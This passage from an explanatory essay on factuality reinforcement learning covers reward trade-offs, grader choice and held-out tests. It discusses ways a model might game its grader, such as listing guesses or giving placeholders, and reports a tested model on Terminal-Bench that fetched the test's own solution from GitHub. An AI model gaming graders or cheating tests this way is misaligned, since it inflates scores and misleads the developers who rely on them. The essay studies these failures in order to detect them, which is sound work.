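The relevance term worked as intended only while the reward for detail was small. At λ = 0.1, the model gave 88% more correct facts than the original but lost the comparison again. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) addresses padding more directly by adding a penalty for long or redundant answers and a reward for general quality. A length penalty discourages padding but encourages leaving things out, and a reward for detail does the reverse, so a developer who corrects one fault needs to watch for the other.

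GPT-4o's preferences can't replace the factuality score either. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues also compared QwQ 32B, a reasoning model, with the non-reasoning model Qwen 2.5 32B. QwQ's precision was lower (38.3% against 51.4%), but GPT-4o preferred its answers 68% of the time. A developer who trained on that preference alone could end up with a model that gives detailed answers GPT-4o prefers, but whose claims are mostly unsupported.

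### What a grader will accept

Training rewards a model for answers that the grader marks as right, even if they are wrong. Suppose a model gets half of all questions right, and the grader passes 95% of its right answers and 2% of its wrong ones. The score is 48.5%. If training teaches the model a style of wrong answer that the grader passes 12% of the time, the score rises to 53.5%, though the model still gets only half the questions right.

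One obvious way for a model to try to raise its score is to list several candidate answers. With a ternary reward and SimpleQA Verified's rule for such lists, a list of three names earns 0, the same as "I don't know". If the grader also mistakenly marked one list in twenty as correct, listing would earn 0.05 on average, and training could well reinforce it. The experiments here include no report of a model learning to do this, so it is only a suspicion for now.

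A model might also raise its score by giving a placeholder instead of an answer. Zhang and colleagues gave their grader instructions that closely follow SimpleQA's, including the rule that a list of guesses is wrong. But they also state four times that a placeholder, such as "the answer" in angle brackets, must be marked wrong. People don't usually repeat a rule that often unless something has gone wrong without it. Perhaps a model had learned to give placeholders because the grader accepted them, but the paper reports no such case.

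The standard precaution is to train with one grader and test with another. Zhang and colleagues used Qwen2.5 72B during training and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b for the final tests, so a trick that worked only on the first grader wouldn't raise the published results. But both graders received the same instructions, which include SimpleQA's contradictory examples about numbers. A model could learn to exploit a fault in the instructions, and changing the grader wouldn't reveal it.

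They therefore also checked 300 answers by hand, 100 each from the original models, models trained for accuracy and models trained with the ternary reward. The final grader matched the human judgments on 91% of the answers. It wrongly accepted only one answer and wrongly rejected 25.

The grader's error counts barely changed across the three stages, which makes it unlikely that grader exploitation explains much of the improvement. Out of a hundred answers per stage, the grader wrongly accepted zero, one and zero. Wrong acceptances should have become more common if training had taught the models to fool it. It wrongly rejected eight, nine and eight, and that number should have fallen if the models had merely learned to phrase right answers more acceptably. A sample of this size can't rule out a small effect.

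Chen, Kulikov and colleagues also used different graders for training and testing. A small Llama model judged relevance during training, and GPT-4o judged it afterwards. They also used a different version of VeriScore in training and the original for the final tests. But both versions follow the same procedure and use a Llama model to check claims, so they may well miss the same errors.

### When the improvement is real

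The best evidence against this suspicion is a gain on tests that played no part in the training. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained a model on 7,000 questions, which a language model wrote to imitate real chatbot requests and spare questions from LongFact, one of their six tests. The table gives precision for the original model and for the one trained with rewards for precision and relevance.

| Test | Before | After | Share of unsupported claims removed |
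|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 60.0% | 79.4% | 49% |
| AlpacaFact | 60.2% | 79.7% | 49% |
| FactBench-Hard | 53.3% | 77.1% | 51% |
| FAVA | 48.3% | 70.3% | 43% |
| Factory-Hard | 22.2% | 54.8% | 42% |
| Biography | 25.9% | 47.1% | 29% |

The last column compares the shares of unsupported claims, so it accounts for some tests having more room for improvement than others. The model improved about as much on AlpacaFact and FactBench-Hard, which draw on varied instructions and chatbot requests, as it did on LongFact. If it had only learned to handle questions shaped like LongFact's, it should have improved much more on LongFact than on the other tests. It improved least on short biographies, which depend most on obscure facts that practice can't supply.

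The model also made more supported claims than before and half as many unsupported ones, so it hadn't simply made fewer claims overall. This result and GPT-4o's slight preference for the model's answers are good evidence that a factuality reward can produce a better model, though some human checking would strengthen it.

It is less clear why the accuracy training by Zhang and colleagues worked. It raised accuracy by 2.4 to 5.9 points on questions the models hadn't seen, so they can't have memorised the answers. But Zhang and colleagues trained a separate model for each question set and tested it on other questions from that set. A model could have become better at recalling facts, or it could have learned what kind of answer the set expects, such as a full name rather than a surname. Testing the model trained on TriviaQA on PopQA would help show which happened.

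A rising reward is weak evidence by itself that a model is getting better at its task, because the reward often includes other things. When the K2 Team trained a specialist model for office tasks, the model's reward rose from 58.9% to 80.2%, but about half of that gain came from avoiding penalties for faulty commands. The reward for the tasks themselves rose from 69.3% to 80.3%.

### Keeping a test out of reach

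Several of these checks depend on having a test that nobody has used for training or selection, like the four benchmarks that Olmo 3's developers set aside. The contents of the test should depend on the fault it is meant to catch. New questions of the same kind will expose a checkpoint that scored well by luck, but not a model that was trained on that kind of question, because the training helps with the new ones too. Catching that second fault requires different instructions and different forms of question. If the worry is that the model has learned what the first grader rewards, the test also needs a different grader with different marking rules.

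A suite held back for final testing also becomes less reliable with repeated use. If a developer sees a poor final score, changes the training and tests again, the suite has started to guide development. After ten such rounds, it has the same selection problem as choosing among the ten checkpoints. A developer can slow this down by limiting the number of final tests in advance and reporting how many it ran.

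Some faults are found only by reading the output. The K2 Team had a language model review 500 attempts that the automatic checker had passed on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. The reviewing model judged that 24 of them had cheated. Counting those as failures would lower the tested model's score from 70.2% to 66.9%. In one attempt, the tested model had searched GitHub for the test's own solution and downloaded what it needed.

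Chen, Kulikov and colleagues did not have people check their long answers. They call the cost prohibitive, citing FActScore's $4 per answer. At that price, checking 200 answers each from the original and trained models would cost $1,600, which seems modest for a project that used 40 Nvidia H100 chips for training and another 32 for marking. The checkers shouldn't know which model wrote which answer. They should also judge whether each answer is useful and complete, because counting false claims again would miss the padding.
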